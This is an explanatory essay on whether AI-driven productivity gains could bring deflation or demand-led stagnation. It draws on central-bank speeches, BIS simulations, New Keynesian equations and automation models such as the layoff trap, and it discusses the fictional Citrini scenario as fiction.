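# Could rapid AI productivity gains bring deflation and stagnation instead of broad prosperity?

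## How more output could come with falling prices and weak spending

Artificial intelligence (AI) may let firms produce much more with the workers and machines they already have. Economists call this a positive supply shock, a sudden rise in how much the economy can produce at a given cost. Similar technologies have raised living standards over the long run. "We have become richer and are working less," the economist Alex Bick says of the period since the industrial revolution, in the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*. In theory, though, AI could make goods cheap while spending fails to keep up with output, leaving the economy with falling prices and idle workers.

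Spending can be weak even as output grows, because the people who earn the money may not spend it. This can happen even though the money from every sale becomes somebody's income, so the economy as a whole always earns enough to buy what it produces. Cheaper goods also let people buy more with the same pay, but they don't have to do so.

Suppose a firm uses AI to do the work of an employee who earned $60,000 a year, and the saving goes to shareholders. If the employee spent 90 cents of each dollar and the shareholders spend 40, spending drops by $30,000 even though total income is unchanged. The share of extra income that a household spends is called its marginal propensity to consume. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital. When the labour share falls, money therefore tends to move to people who save more of it.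 The firm might instead cut its prices, sell more and keep its staff if customers want more of the product. Bick notes that a firm with rising productivity and little growth in demand may end up with fewer employees.

Somebody else can borrow the shareholders' savings to build a factory or a house, so their saving need not reduce aggregate demand, the total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreigners. Interest rates are supposed to keep that spending high enough. The natural rate of interest, or r*, is the inflation-adjusted rate at which spending matches what the economy can produce and inflation is stable. When people want to save more, r* falls, and the central bank has to cut its own rate too. It cannot cut far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead of lending at a loss. This limit is called the lower bound. Secular stagnation is a lasting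 shortage of demand that occurs because the lower bound keeps interest rates above r*.

It is unclear whether AI would raise or lower r*, the neutral real interest rate. Musalem (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes forces in both directions in the speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. Lasting productivity growth raises r* because households borrow against higher future incomes and firms want to invest. But worker displacement, a lower labour share and more inequality could lower it.

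This kind of slump can happen while output grows. Potential output is what the economy can produce without pushing inflation up, and the output gap is actual output minus potential. Suppose potential output rises from 100 to 106 in a year, entirely because each worker produces 6% more, while spending rises only enough to buy 103. Output has grown 3% but is 2.8% below potential. Firms need 2.8% fewer workers than a year earlier, and firms with unused capacity have a reason to cut prices.

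### Which prices fall, and why

Deflation is a sustained fall in the general level of prices, so a steep fall in only some prices does not count. Suppose the services that AI makes cheaper account for a tenth of household spending, and their prices fall by 20% in a year while all other prices rise by 3%. The average price still rises by 0.7%. If inflation was 3% the year before, this is disinflation, which means prices are still rising but more slowly. Households may also use the money they save on software to eat out more, which would push up restaurant prices.

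The distinction is hard to make in practice. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015), a historical study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, classed a deflation as persistent only if the price level fell cumulatively over at least five years.

The cause of a deflation matters more than its length. In a supply-led deflation, cheaper production pulls prices down while output and incomes rise. In a demand-led deflation, people spend too little, and sellers cut prices to find buyers. In the speech *Deflation* (2002), Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor and later its chairman, attributed almost all deflations to a collapse in demand. He added in a footnote that rapid productivity gains could in principle also cause deflation, and that prices would then fall during a boom. He knew of no unambiguous example, though he considered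 China a possible one.

Economic historians have been more willing to identify examples of good deflation, in which prices fall because supply grows. Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, judged the deflation of the late nineteenth century to be mainly of this kind. But the example is not unambiguous. According to Bordo and Redish, in *Is Deflation depressing?*, prices fell before 1896 both because production was expanding and because money was scarce.

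If AI ever brings deflation, we should also expect both supply and demand to contribute, since the same software can lower a firm's costs and leave its employees without pay. By the textbook test, supply is the cause if output rises as prices fall. That test would have failed in the example above, where output grew by 3% during a demand shortage. The right test compares output with potential output, which nobody can observe directly.

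### From wages to prices

Productivity usually affects prices through unit labour cost, the labour cost of one unit of output. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates it as hourly pay divided by labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. Unit labour cost therefore grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth. If wages grow by 3.5% a year and productivity by 1.5%, unit labour cost grows by 2%, which matches the inflation target of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. If productivity growth jumps to 4% and wage growth stays at 3.5%, unit labour cost falls by 0.5% a year. Firms that keep the same margin over labour costs will then cut their prices at the same rate.

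Something close to this happened in the third quarter of 2026. Hourly pay in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 2.9% and productivity at 3.6%, so unit labour cost fell at a rate of 0.7%. But one quarter is weak evidence, and unit labour cost rose by 2.4% over the full year.

Firms may also keep the saving as profit. The labour share equals unit labour cost divided by price, so if unit labour cost falls by 0.5% a year while prices keep rising by 2%, a labour share of 60% drops to about 58.5% after one year and 47% after ten. Alternatively, competition for workers may raise wage growth to 6%. Unit labour cost then grows at 2% again, and neither inflation nor the labour share has to change. A productivity surge can therefore lead to lower prices, higher profits or higher pay, and the growth rate of productivity alone does not determine which.

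Whether prices fall as output grows depends partly on total spending, which nominal GDP measures. Nominal GDP is the money value of output before correcting for price changes, and its growth rate is roughly output growth plus inflation. If nominal GDP grows by 4% a year and output by 5%, prices must fall by about 1% a year. If the central bank gets nominal GDP to grow by 7% instead, the same output growth comes with about 2% inflation.

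Labour productivity can also rise without better technology if each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, corrects for that. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog (2026) gives data centres as an example. Building them adds to capital and could raise labour productivity, but TFP improves only if output grows by more than the added capital accounts for.

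US inflation is rising in late 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026) reports that prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year earlier by the Fed's preferred measure. Energy is one of the main causes, according to Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026), so AI accounts for at most part of the rise.

The risk of deflation comes later, because AI is still in an investment phase. Musalem points to demand for data centres, electricity and memory chips, and to consumer spending by households whose AI shares have risen in value. This adds to demand before AI has added much to supply. In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) therefore expect that AI could raise inflation first and lower it later, as productivity gains spread.

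### How falling prices do harm

If prices did fall, they could harm the economy through interest rates, debts, wages or postponed purchases. But each kind of harm depends on conditions that a productivity boom may not meet.

Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. When people expect prices to fall by 1% a year, a loan at 3% has a real rate of 4%. Normally the central bank can offset this by cutting its rate. It can't do so once its rate is at the lower bound, near zero, so each extra point of expected deflation raises the real rate by a point. Bernanke gives the example of the early 1930s, when US prices fell by about 10% a year. Even at zero interest, someone who took out a one-year loan repaid it in dollars worth about 10% more, a prohibitive cost for anyone who wanted to build a house or a factory. Spending drops as a result, which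 makes prices fall faster and raises the real rate again.

A central bank can avoid the trap if it can set its rate at r* plus expected inflation, the level that keeps spending at potential. If r* is 2% and prices are expected to fall by 1% a year, that level is 1%, which the bank can set. If r* is only 0.5%, the level is minus 0.5%, which may be out of reach. Gentle deflation therefore doesn't create the trap as long as r* exceeds the rate at which prices fall, and that depends largely on which of Musalem's two forces is stronger. The Fed's rate stood between 3.75% and 4% in November 2026, which leaves it plenty of room to cut. Bernanke also insisted that a central bank whose rate is at zero still has other tools, such as buying bonds.

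Falling prices can do more damage through debt, because a loan contract fixes the sum owed whatever happens to prices. Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year and owes $200,000, or four years' income. If prices and its pay both fall by 10%, it earns $45,000 and still owes $200,000, nearly four and a half years' income. The lender gains what the household loses, but lenders tend to spend a smaller share of each extra dollar than borrowers do, so total spending falls.

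*The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (Fisher, 1933) describes how this process can feed on itself. Alarmed people and firms with too much debt sell goods and assets at distress prices to pay it down. As they repay their banks, deposits shrink, less money circulates, and prices fall. Lower prices reduce business profits and net worth, so some firms go bankrupt and others cut output and jobs. The survivors lose confidence and hoard cash, which pushes prices down further. Fisher estimated that Americans reduced their debts by about 20% between 1929 and March 1933, while the amount each dollar could buy rose by about 75%. Despite the repayments, their remaining debt was therefore worth about 40% more in goods than the original (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4).

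Fisher thought that such debts most often began with new chances of large profits, such as those from inventions, and AI firms are borrowing heavily. Aldasoro and colleagues count $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. But Fisher also thought that deflation did far less harm when there was little debt. An important difference from 1933 is that in a productivity boom, the money incomes from which borrowers repay their debts could keep rising while prices fall. In the unit labour cost example, wages grow by 3.5% a year while prices fall by 0.5%, so the average borrower's debt shrinks relative to pay. The danger is to borrowers whose own income drops, such as people who lose their jobs to AI.

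History also gives less reason to worry about falling prices than Fisher's theory does. In data for up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013, Borio and colleagues found no evidence that high debt had made falls in consumer prices more damaging. They did find harm when private debt was combined with falling property prices.

Falling prices can lead to job losses because employers find it hard to cut wages. When a firm's selling prices fall by 3% and it cannot lower pay, each hour of work costs about 3% more relative to the price of what it sells, which gives it a reason to cut jobs. Economists disagree about how rigid wages are. *Deflation and Monetary Policy in a Historical Perspective* (Bordo and Filardo, 2004) reviewed the research and called it inconclusive. Pay changes cluster at zero, as they would if employers avoided cuts. Yet pay cuts were far from rare in Japan, Switzerland and the United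 States, and workers seem to accept them more readily once they are used to low inflation or deflation.

Deflation caused purely by productivity growth would not require average pay to fall. The economist George Selgin has argued that prices should fall at the rate of productivity growth, so that money wages can stay stable. But pay in some occupations could still have to fall. Suppose AI lowers the market value of translators' work by a tenth. With 2% inflation, employers can achieve most of that reduction in real terms by freezing pay for five years. With flat or falling prices, they have to cut pay outright, and if they won't, they will cut jobs.

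Popular accounts of deflation overstate how much buyers contribute to a slump by waiting for lower prices. If prices fall by 1% a year, someone who puts off buying a $1,000 refrigerator for a year saves only $10 and has to go without a refrigerator in the meantime. People also can't postpone spending on rent, food and repairs. Deflation of 10% a year would give buyers a much stronger reason to wait, but even then the gain from waiting is largely the high real interest rate seen from the buyer's side, so it should not be counted as a separate effect.

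### Three possible outcomes

The best outcome is broad prosperity with stable or gently falling prices. Output grows about as fast as potential, unemployment stays low, and pay rises faster than prices across most occupations. Any deflation then passes the gains to consumers, and the harms described above mostly do not occur.

AI could also bring growth that benefits few people. In this scenario, owners of capital spend or invest enough to keep output near potential, so there is no slump and inflation may even be on target. But labour's share of income falls, and many households' real incomes stagnate even as GDP grows.

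The remaining possibility is a demand slump. Spending falls short of potential output, unemployment rises, nominal GDP grows weakly or shrinks, and interest rates reach their lower bound, so the central bank can't cut them further.

Output can grow in all three cases, and prices can fall in both broad prosperity and a slump, so neither growth nor prices alone can distinguish the cases. Unemployment, the labour share and nominal GDP are better guides. An economy can also move from one case to another over time. If a few owners receive most of the gains and spending depends on their investment, the end of the investment boom could turn narrowly shared growth into a slump.

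## What standard macroeconomic models say about a productivity surge

Whether cheaper production makes prices fall depends largely on how fast spending catches up. Central banks usually study such questions with New Keynesian models. In these models, households choose between spending now and saving, and firms change prices only occasionally, so output can stay above or below potential for a while. A productivity surge can push inflation up or down at first, depending mostly on whether people expected the surge.

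### The New Keynesian benchmark

Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses a standard model with two main equations. Without the terms for credit spreads and random disturbances, the first is:

x = xᵉ − (r − r*) / σ

Here x is this year's output gap, xᵉ is the gap people expect next year, and r is the real interest rate. When r is above r*, saving pays well, so households and firms postpone purchases and output falls below potential. Spending today rises when people expect a strong economy next year. σ (sigma) measures how much households dislike uneven spending from year to year. The higher it is, the less they respond to interest rates.

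The second equation describes how firms set prices:

π = βπᵉ + λc

Here π is inflation minus the central bank's target, and πᵉ is the value of π that firms expect next year. Firms look ahead because they may not be able to change their prices again soon. c is the cost of producing one more unit, relative to prices and compared with its normal level, and λ (lambda) is how strongly c affects inflation. β (beta) is slightly below one because firms care a little less about the future than about the present.

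The same model gives a formula for the natural rate:

r* = ρ + σg

Impatience, ρ (rho), is the return that people demand for waiting even if they expect no growth. Expected consumption growth is g, which in the simple model equals growth in potential output. People who expect to be richer next year want to spend some of that money now, and only a higher interest rate persuades them to wait. If impatience is 1% and σ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 1.5% to 3% lifts r* from 2.5% to 4%. If σ is 2, the same rise lifts r* from 4% to 7%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can only estimate roughly.

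Suppose the central bank misses the rise from 2.5% to 4% and keeps the real rate at 2.5% for two years. With σ at 1, output is 3% above potential in the first year and 1.5% above in the second. The first-year gap is larger because people also expect a strong second year. If each point of output gap adds 0.2 points to inflation, inflation is about 0.9 points above target in the first year and 0.3 points above in the second.

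In the textbook version of the model, firms' costs move only with the output gap. Inflation then stays on target as long as the central bank keeps the real rate at r*, however fast productivity grows. Inflation drops below target only if output is below potential or people expect it to be. So unless the central bank aims for falling prices, deflation in this model always comes from too little demand, even when a technology boom sets it off. Lenzu notes that the textbook version needs restrictive assumptions, such as flexible wages and competitive labour markets. Without them, productivity and input costs can move inflation even when the output gap is zero.

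### Foreseen gains and surprises

Suppose an economy can produce 100 this year and 103 next year, because AI will make its workers more productive. In the model, households that foresee the gain and expect to share in it raise their spending to 103 at once if the real interest rate doesn't change. Firms can still produce only 100 without strain, so they pay overtime and outbid each other for staff and materials, which raises costs and prices. With σ at 1, the central bank would have to raise the real rate by 3 percentage points for a year to hold spending at 100.

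If the gain is a surprise, supply rises before demand. Firms can produce 103, but customers still plan to spend about 100, so firms cut prices to compete for them. Much the same happens if people notice the gain but doubt that any of it will reach them. But perfectly rational households would spend more as soon as they saw a lasting gain, so a long shortfall in demand requires slow learning or lasting doubt.

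Early simulations of AI's effect on inflation came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) first scored US industries by their exposure to AI. They used a survey on which of 52 workplace abilities are related to each of ten AI applications to calculate the exposure of each occupation, and then of each industry. Finance and insurance were among the most exposed industries, while farming and transport were among the least.

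They then assumed that AI raises TFP growth for ten years, with bigger gains in more exposed industries. Their model includes the goods and services that industries buy from each other. It also includes a central bank that follows a Taylor-type rule, raising its interest rate when inflation or output is too high and cutting it when either is too low.

When nobody anticipates the gains, inflation in the simulation first falls and the central bank cuts its interest rate. Incomes and investment then grow, demand catches up, and inflation rises moderately, leaving the interest rate higher than it started. When people do anticipate the gains, inflation rises immediately. They also consume more and invest less, which slows output growth at first. Expectations change the path of inflation but hardly affect its final level.

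Price changes differ across industries. The industries whose output grows most also have the largest falls in prices and hours worked, so an industry can grow quickly while needing less labour. An industry's own exposure to AI is a poor predictor of its long-run growth, because demand and the cost of its inputs matter more. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, the same rise in aggregate productivity also increases output twice as much when it occurs in industries that make consumption goods as in those that make investment goods.

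The model does not predict which of the two paths will occur, because its users choose whether people in it anticipate the productivity gains. BIS economists judged in *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) that the surprise case was more likely, because earlier general-purpose technologies had lowered inflation at first. The investment boom since then looks more like the case in which people anticipate the gains, and by July 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS thought inflation could rise first.

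Job losses could make the disinflation last longer. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation* that displaced workers will take longer to find jobs if their skills differ a lot from those needed for new tasks. These workers consume less in the meantime, and some may never work again.

### When people spend the gains early

In the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Serdar Ozkan simulate a news shock, in which people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Output and inflation rise at once, although potential output has not changed, and the Fed raises its rate. The expected gains may not arrive, but if they do so on schedule, potential output grows, inflation falls back towards 2%, and the Fed can cut its rate.

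If the gains do not arrive, growth in output and investment drops sharply after a year. Inflation stays high because demand remains elevated from the optimistic phase but potential output has not risen. The Fed therefore keeps its rate above normal even though the economy is barely growing. An AI disappointment could thus cause stagnation without deflation. In another simulation, the gains arrive but the Fed never raises its rate. Inflation stays above target even after productivity improves, because r* has risen, so an unchanged rate stimulates the economy more than before.

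Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, applied this reasoning to interest rates at a Hoover Institution conference in May 2026. According to the Chicago Fed, Goolsbee assumed that the central bank follows a Taylor rule that tracks r*. Under that rule, when inflation is at 2% and output is at potential, the policy rate is r* plus 2%. If r* rises from 2.5% to 4%, the policy rate should rise from 4.5% to 6%. Goolsbee concluded that the right response depends on whether people anticipated the gains. Unexpected gains tend to contain inflation and allow lower rates, while anticipated gains may require higher ones. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise to prevent overheating," Goolsbee said in remarks that Reuters (2026) reported two days before the conference.

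Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) describes Goolsbee's test as whether the current boom is more like 1995 or 1999. In 1995, productivity was speeding up but few people had noticed, so the Fed could leave rates alone. By 1999, the boom was well known, share prices reflected it, and the Fed raised rates. In 2026, Goolsbee worries about early demand from data centres and shareholders, which Musalem also points to. Kevin Warsh, who was about to become Fed chair, thought AI might increase supply much more than demand.

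Goolsbee repeated the warning in November (Schneider, 2026, *Goolsbee says the Fed's job right now is to keep AI surge*). He had said in May that a shock such as higher oil prices makes the problem worse (Reuters, 2026). The US situation in late 2026 is similar, with energy one of the main causes of inflation.

The argument is convincing for the investment phase. Lenzu calculates that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grew by more than 65% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 9% for the rest of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. AI spending contributed at least one percentage point to US growth. But the argument doesn't establish what happens after the build-out. Investors have already acted on their hopes, and employees who expect AI to take their jobs have little reason to spend more.

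Lenzu also doubts that AI will lower firms' costs quickly. AI reduces inflation only if it raises productivity by more than it raises the real cost of inputs. If a firm's productivity rises 3% but the cost of its specialists, chips and computing rises 4%, each unit costs about 1% more to produce. Firms that adopt AI also have to retrain staff, clean up data and run old and new systems side by side, which can reduce output at first. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

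Some of the measured productivity gains may not reflect lower costs. Most studies of firms that use AI compare revenue with inputs because they lack data on each firm's prices, so a firm that uses AI to sell the same product at a higher price appears more productive. Lenzu reports early evidence that firms use AI disproportionately in marketing, customer support and other activities that bring in revenue. If so, AI may be raising profits more than it is reducing costs.

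AI could also change λ in the second equation, which measures how strongly costs affect inflation. Software that adjusts prices more often would raise λ, so inflation would react faster to a boom or a slump. If AI helps large firms gain market power and watch each other's prices, λ could fall instead. Lenzu considers the net effect ambiguous.

### Why households may hold back

Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, finds it hardly realistic that people know the size and persistence of future productivity gains. Lane is a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank, and a colleague delivered the speech on Lane's behalf in July. It identifies several reasons why spending might follow supply with a delay:

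- **Slow learning.** Households and firms find out what AI does to incomes and jobs as it happens, and adapt their spending gradually.
- **Habits.** If people judge their consumption by what they are used to, they raise it in small steps even after a large increase in income.
- **Precautionary saving.** People may not know whether they personally will gain or lose.

The third reason can reduce spending even when the average gain is certain. Suppose AI raises the pay of nine workers in ten by 10% and cuts the pay of the tenth by 60%. Average pay rises 3%, but before the change every worker faces a one-in-ten risk of losing most of their income. Many would save more until they knew which group they were in.

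Demand also depends on who receives the income. Lane distinguishes labour-augmenting technology, which lets the same workers produce more and raises their pay, from capital-augmenting technology, whose gains go to owners of capital. Those gains make incomes more unequal, which could hold back demand. But if machines and workers are hard to substitute for each other, better machines make workers scarcer and raise their share of income. In the 2024 BIS simulations, it made little difference whether AI augmented labour or capital. The weaker demand Lane describes seems to require a larger shift of income, or a bigger gap in spending habits, than that model contains.

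Lane also describes factors that push inflation up, mostly from the build-out of AI. Developing and using AI takes a lot of computing power, so firms must invest heavily before the gains arrive. Data centres also raise demand for energy, which pushes up prices until supply catches up. Lane cites a simulation in which AI raises US electricity prices by 8.6% by 2030. Households would notice that on their bills, but electricity is a small part of consumer spending, so the direct effect on overall inflation would be modest.

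How much of this demand each region gets depends on where AI and its equipment are produced. If AI production stays in the United States and China, and most of the equipment comes from Asia, Europe will have less of the investment boom but will still pay more for commodities and components. Lane describes a case in which Europe licenses foreign AI and earns high incomes from it, while investors move their money to the United States and China. Europe's r* would fall because there would be little to invest in at home. Europe could then have weak demand while the same technology causes overheating elsewhere.

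### A higher level or faster growth

The formula for r* includes expected growth, so a productivity surge's effect on r* depends on how long people expect the surge to last. A boost that they expect to fade lowers r*, as Musalem explains in a note to the speech on productivity. Suppose productivity is 2% higher than usual this year and people expect half of that gain to disappear by next year. Expected growth drops from 1.5% to 0.5%, and r* falls from 2.5% to 1.5%. A one-time jump that people expect to be permanent leaves r* at 2.5%, because growth after the jump is the same as before.

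AI is more likely to spread over many years. Lane describes an S-shaped path in which adoption starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. If adoption lifted growth from 1.5% to 3% for ten years, output would end up about 16% higher than otherwise, and r* would be 4% during the surge. Once people expected growth to slow again, r* would return to 2.5%. It would stay at 4% only if AI kept growth at 3%, for example by making research more productive.

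No one can tell these two cases apart while the surge is under way. Lenzu points to the information technology boom, which raised US trend TFP growth by about one percentage point for roughly a decade before the effect faded. The Chicago Fed puts average labour productivity growth since 2023 at 2.5% a year, up from 1.1% between 2011 and 2019. With σ at 1, r* would be 1.4 points higher if people expected all of that increase to last and consumption to grow with it, but it would not rise if they thought the increase was a temporary recovery.

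Demand is more likely to be weak at the end of a surge than at the beginning. Suppose r* falls from 4% back to 2.5%, but the central bank thinks the boom is continuing and keeps the real rate at 4% for two years. This reverses the earlier example, so inflation would be about 0.9 points below target in the first year. With a 2% target, inflation would be 1.1%, which is disinflation but still short of deflation. If people expected the mistake to last five years, the same equations imply that inflation would be 4.5 points below target, and prices would fall by 2.5%. Few economists believe that distant expectations have such strong effects, but a persistent error is clearly more dangerous than a brief one.

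### What the models leave out

Most of these simulations take productivity growth as given. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan acknowledge that interest rates might affect it, because expensive credit can slow firms' adoption of AI. A central bank that raises rates to fight overheating could then delay the productivity gains that would eventually bring inflation down.

The models also tend to assume that the central bank is free to cut interest rates. In the 2024 BIS model, when the productivity gains come as a surprise, a rate cut helps demand catch up with supply. If rates were already at their lower bound, the central bank could not make that cut, and inflation would fall further and for longer.

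The simplest standard models have a single representative household that earns all wages and profits. If AI moves $100 billion from employees to shareholders, this household's total income and spending do not change. Such a model cannot show a demand shortage caused by income shifting to people who save more of it. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* simulates two types of households with different marginal propensities to consume. In one scenario, firms stop automating further tasks because too few customers can buy what the machines would produce.

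## Models in which the gains miss the people who spend

Workers who lose their jobs to AI are also customers, mostly of other firms. If the savings go to owners who spend less of the money than the workers would have, widespread automation could reduce the sales that all firms depend on. Models of this process give good reason to think that firms could automate more than is good for them, but weaker reason to expect a lasting slump, which would also require owners to leave much of their gains unspent and policymakers to do too little in response.

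### The Citrini scenario

The best-known version of the argument is a fictional memo dated June 2028, *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), by the investment research firm CitriniResearch and the entrepreneur Alap Shah. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak, and the lack of a government plan threatens to speed up a deflationary spiral. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices dipped when it came out in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

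In the story, AI agents become good enough to do most office work. Firms lay off staff, their profits jump, and they spend the money on more AI. Some laid-off workers move into lower-paid work, which pushes down pay there too. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy still more AI to protect their margins. The labour share drops from 56% in 2024 to 46% in 2028. Firms then default on loans, and lenders start to doubt whether even borrowers with excellent credit can repay their mortgages.

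In Citrini's scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary consumer spending by 3% to 4%. Job losses alone are unlikely to cause a drop that large. White-collar workers account for about 75% of discretionary spending in the scenario, so if 2% of them lost their jobs and stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only about 1.5%, unless they had been unusually big spenders. Most of the remaining drop has to come from people who still have jobs but save more because they are afraid of losing them, as Citrini describes.

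Citrini also describes a feedback loop "with no natural brake". This is puzzling because firms that can see their customers disappearing seem to have a reason to stop, as they do in the BIS's 2026 simulation.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers an explanation of why firms might not hold back from layoffs. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but suffers only a small part of the lost sales, because most of those sales would have gone to its rivals.

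Their model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm has many tasks, and one worker does each task for a wage w. AI can do a task at cost c, so automating it saves:

s = w − c

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. A firm that automates a share α (alpha) of its tasks also pays an integration cost of kα²/2, averaged over all its tasks. The friction k determines how quickly the cost of automating one more task rises.

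Workers spend a share λ of their income on the product. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the earlier pricing equation.) Workers who lose their jobs recover a share η (eta) of their old wage, through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the product by:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Owners spend nothing on the product. The firms' output is fixed, so weaker spending lowers the price, and all firms lose the same amount of revenue. If ā is the average share of tasks that the N firms automate, one firm's gain in profit per task is:

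sα − ℓā − kα²/2

When a firm automates one more task, it collects s, but it bears only 1/N of the lost spending. It keeps automating until the saving no longer covers its own share of the lost sales plus the integration cost:

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms maximised their joint profit, they would count all the lost spending:

α = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between these two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of competitors. The first formula does not depend on what rivals do, so a firm gains from automating at that rate even if it knows that every other firm will hold back. An agreement to hold back would therefore fail, because each firm would profit by breaking it.

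Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30 per task, λ is 0.5, η is 0.30, k is 1 and there are ten firms. These values are illustrative, not estimates. Automating a task saves a firm 0.70 and reduces spending on the product by 0.35, but the ten firms share that loss, so the firm that automates loses only 0.035 in sales. Each firm therefore automates 66.5% of its tasks, although joint profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

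| Per task | No automation | Highest joint profit | Each firm for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share automated | 0% | 35% | 66.5% |
| Workers' income | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Fall in revenue | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Gain in profit | 0 | 0.061 | 0.012 |

The firms automate nearly twice as much as they should and earn about a fifth of the profit they could have had. Workers lose much more. Competition therefore leaves both groups worse off than if the firms had all automated less.

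The result depends heavily on how much income laid-off workers recover. If they recover 20% of their old pay instead of 30%, firms make about 0.02 less profit per task than if none had automated. If they recover 60%, firms make 0.109 out of a possible 0.125, so the trap hardly matters to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think recovery will be incomplete, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1 and firms would automate too little.

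Without integration costs, the trap can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm does what is best for itself and all of them lose. Suppose there are ten firms, and workers spend 90% of their income on the sector's product and recover only 10% of lost pay. If the wage for a task is 1, automating it reduces the sector's sales by 0.81 and saves the firm 0.70. The firm bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 0.081, so it automates everything. When all ten firms do so, each loses 0.11 per task.

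### How far the trap supports the spiral

The basic model has one sector, fixed wages, fixed output, owners who buy nothing from the sector, and no central bank. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions, and the gap remains in most cases.

Spending by owners may do little to reduce automation. If owners spend a share h of their profits on the product, each firm behaves as if there were N(1 − h) + h firms in the market. With ten firms and h at one half, that number is 5.5, and the automation rate falls only from 66.5% to 63.6%. The best joint rate remains 35%. Most of what a firm's owners spend goes to its rivals, so the firm still has little reason to automate less.

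Wages could also fall as more people look for work. Automation would then save firms less money, so they would automate less, but each firm would still ignore the sales its rivals lose when it replaces workers. If wages fell nearly to the cost of AI, firms would have almost no reason to replace anyone, but their workers would be poor. New firms don't solve the problem either, because with more competitors, each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

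Better AI widens the gap. If a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, a firm expects to take customers from its rivals by automating. Its rivals automate too, so no firm gains market share. But higher output also lowers the price, so each dollar buys more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore don't claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

All this supports the claim that firms could automate too much, but it falls short of showing Citrini's spiral. In the basic model, workers lose jobs and weak spending lowers the price, but firms still sell everything they produce, and output never falls.

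The model has no spiral either, because firms decide once how much to automate, and weak sales do not make them automate more. In the worked example, integration costs stop them at about two-thirds of tasks. Producing Citrini's loop would require an extra assumption, such as that firms under financial pressure look harder for savings.

The model also doesn't count firms' spending on automation as anyone's income. At an automation rate of 66.5%, each firm spends 0.20 per task on AI and 0.22 on integration, together almost as much as the 0.47 that workers lose. In a whole economy, this money would go to chipmakers, electricians and consultants, who would spend part of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the problem, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. Lost wages do have that effect, but other sectors also receive what suppliers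 earn and what customers save on cheaper products, so the net effect could go either way.

A central bank could fill a gap in total spending by cutting interest rates, even if firms still automated too much. In the model, universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, would also support spending without changing how much firms automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation to discourage firms from automating too much, which is a separate problem from a shortage of demand.

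Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be evidence for their theory. Cost-saving technology should normally raise profits, so a fall would be hard to explain without lost demand. They expect to see this first in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support and software services. They acknowledge that layoffs on the necessary scale had not happened when they wrote in March 2026.

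### Too little saving or too little demand

In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues model how automation can hurt an economy by reducing saving. People in the model work and save when young and live off their savings when old. When software lasts longer, firms need fewer people to write new code, so wages eventually fall and the young save less. The next generation then has less capital to work with, and output can end up lower than before the technology improved.

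In the model of Benzell and colleagues, the economy shrinks because people save too little, whereas in a demand slump people try to save more than others want to invest. More spending would help in a slump, but in the model it could reduce investment further. Their work therefore supports the fear that automation could make people poorer, but not the fear that it would cause deflation.

Gries and Naudé (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth*, model something closer to stagnation. They drop the usual assumption of a single representative household, so that weak demand can limit growth. If AI can easily replace workers, labour's share of income falls, demand weakens and growth slows despite the better technology. If it can't, growth may still disappoint because the economy does not use all the capacity that AI creates. The model predicts slow growth rather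 than a crash, and this result depends on demand limiting growth for a long time. Standard growth models instead assume that prices and interest rates eventually bring spending up to what the economy can produce.

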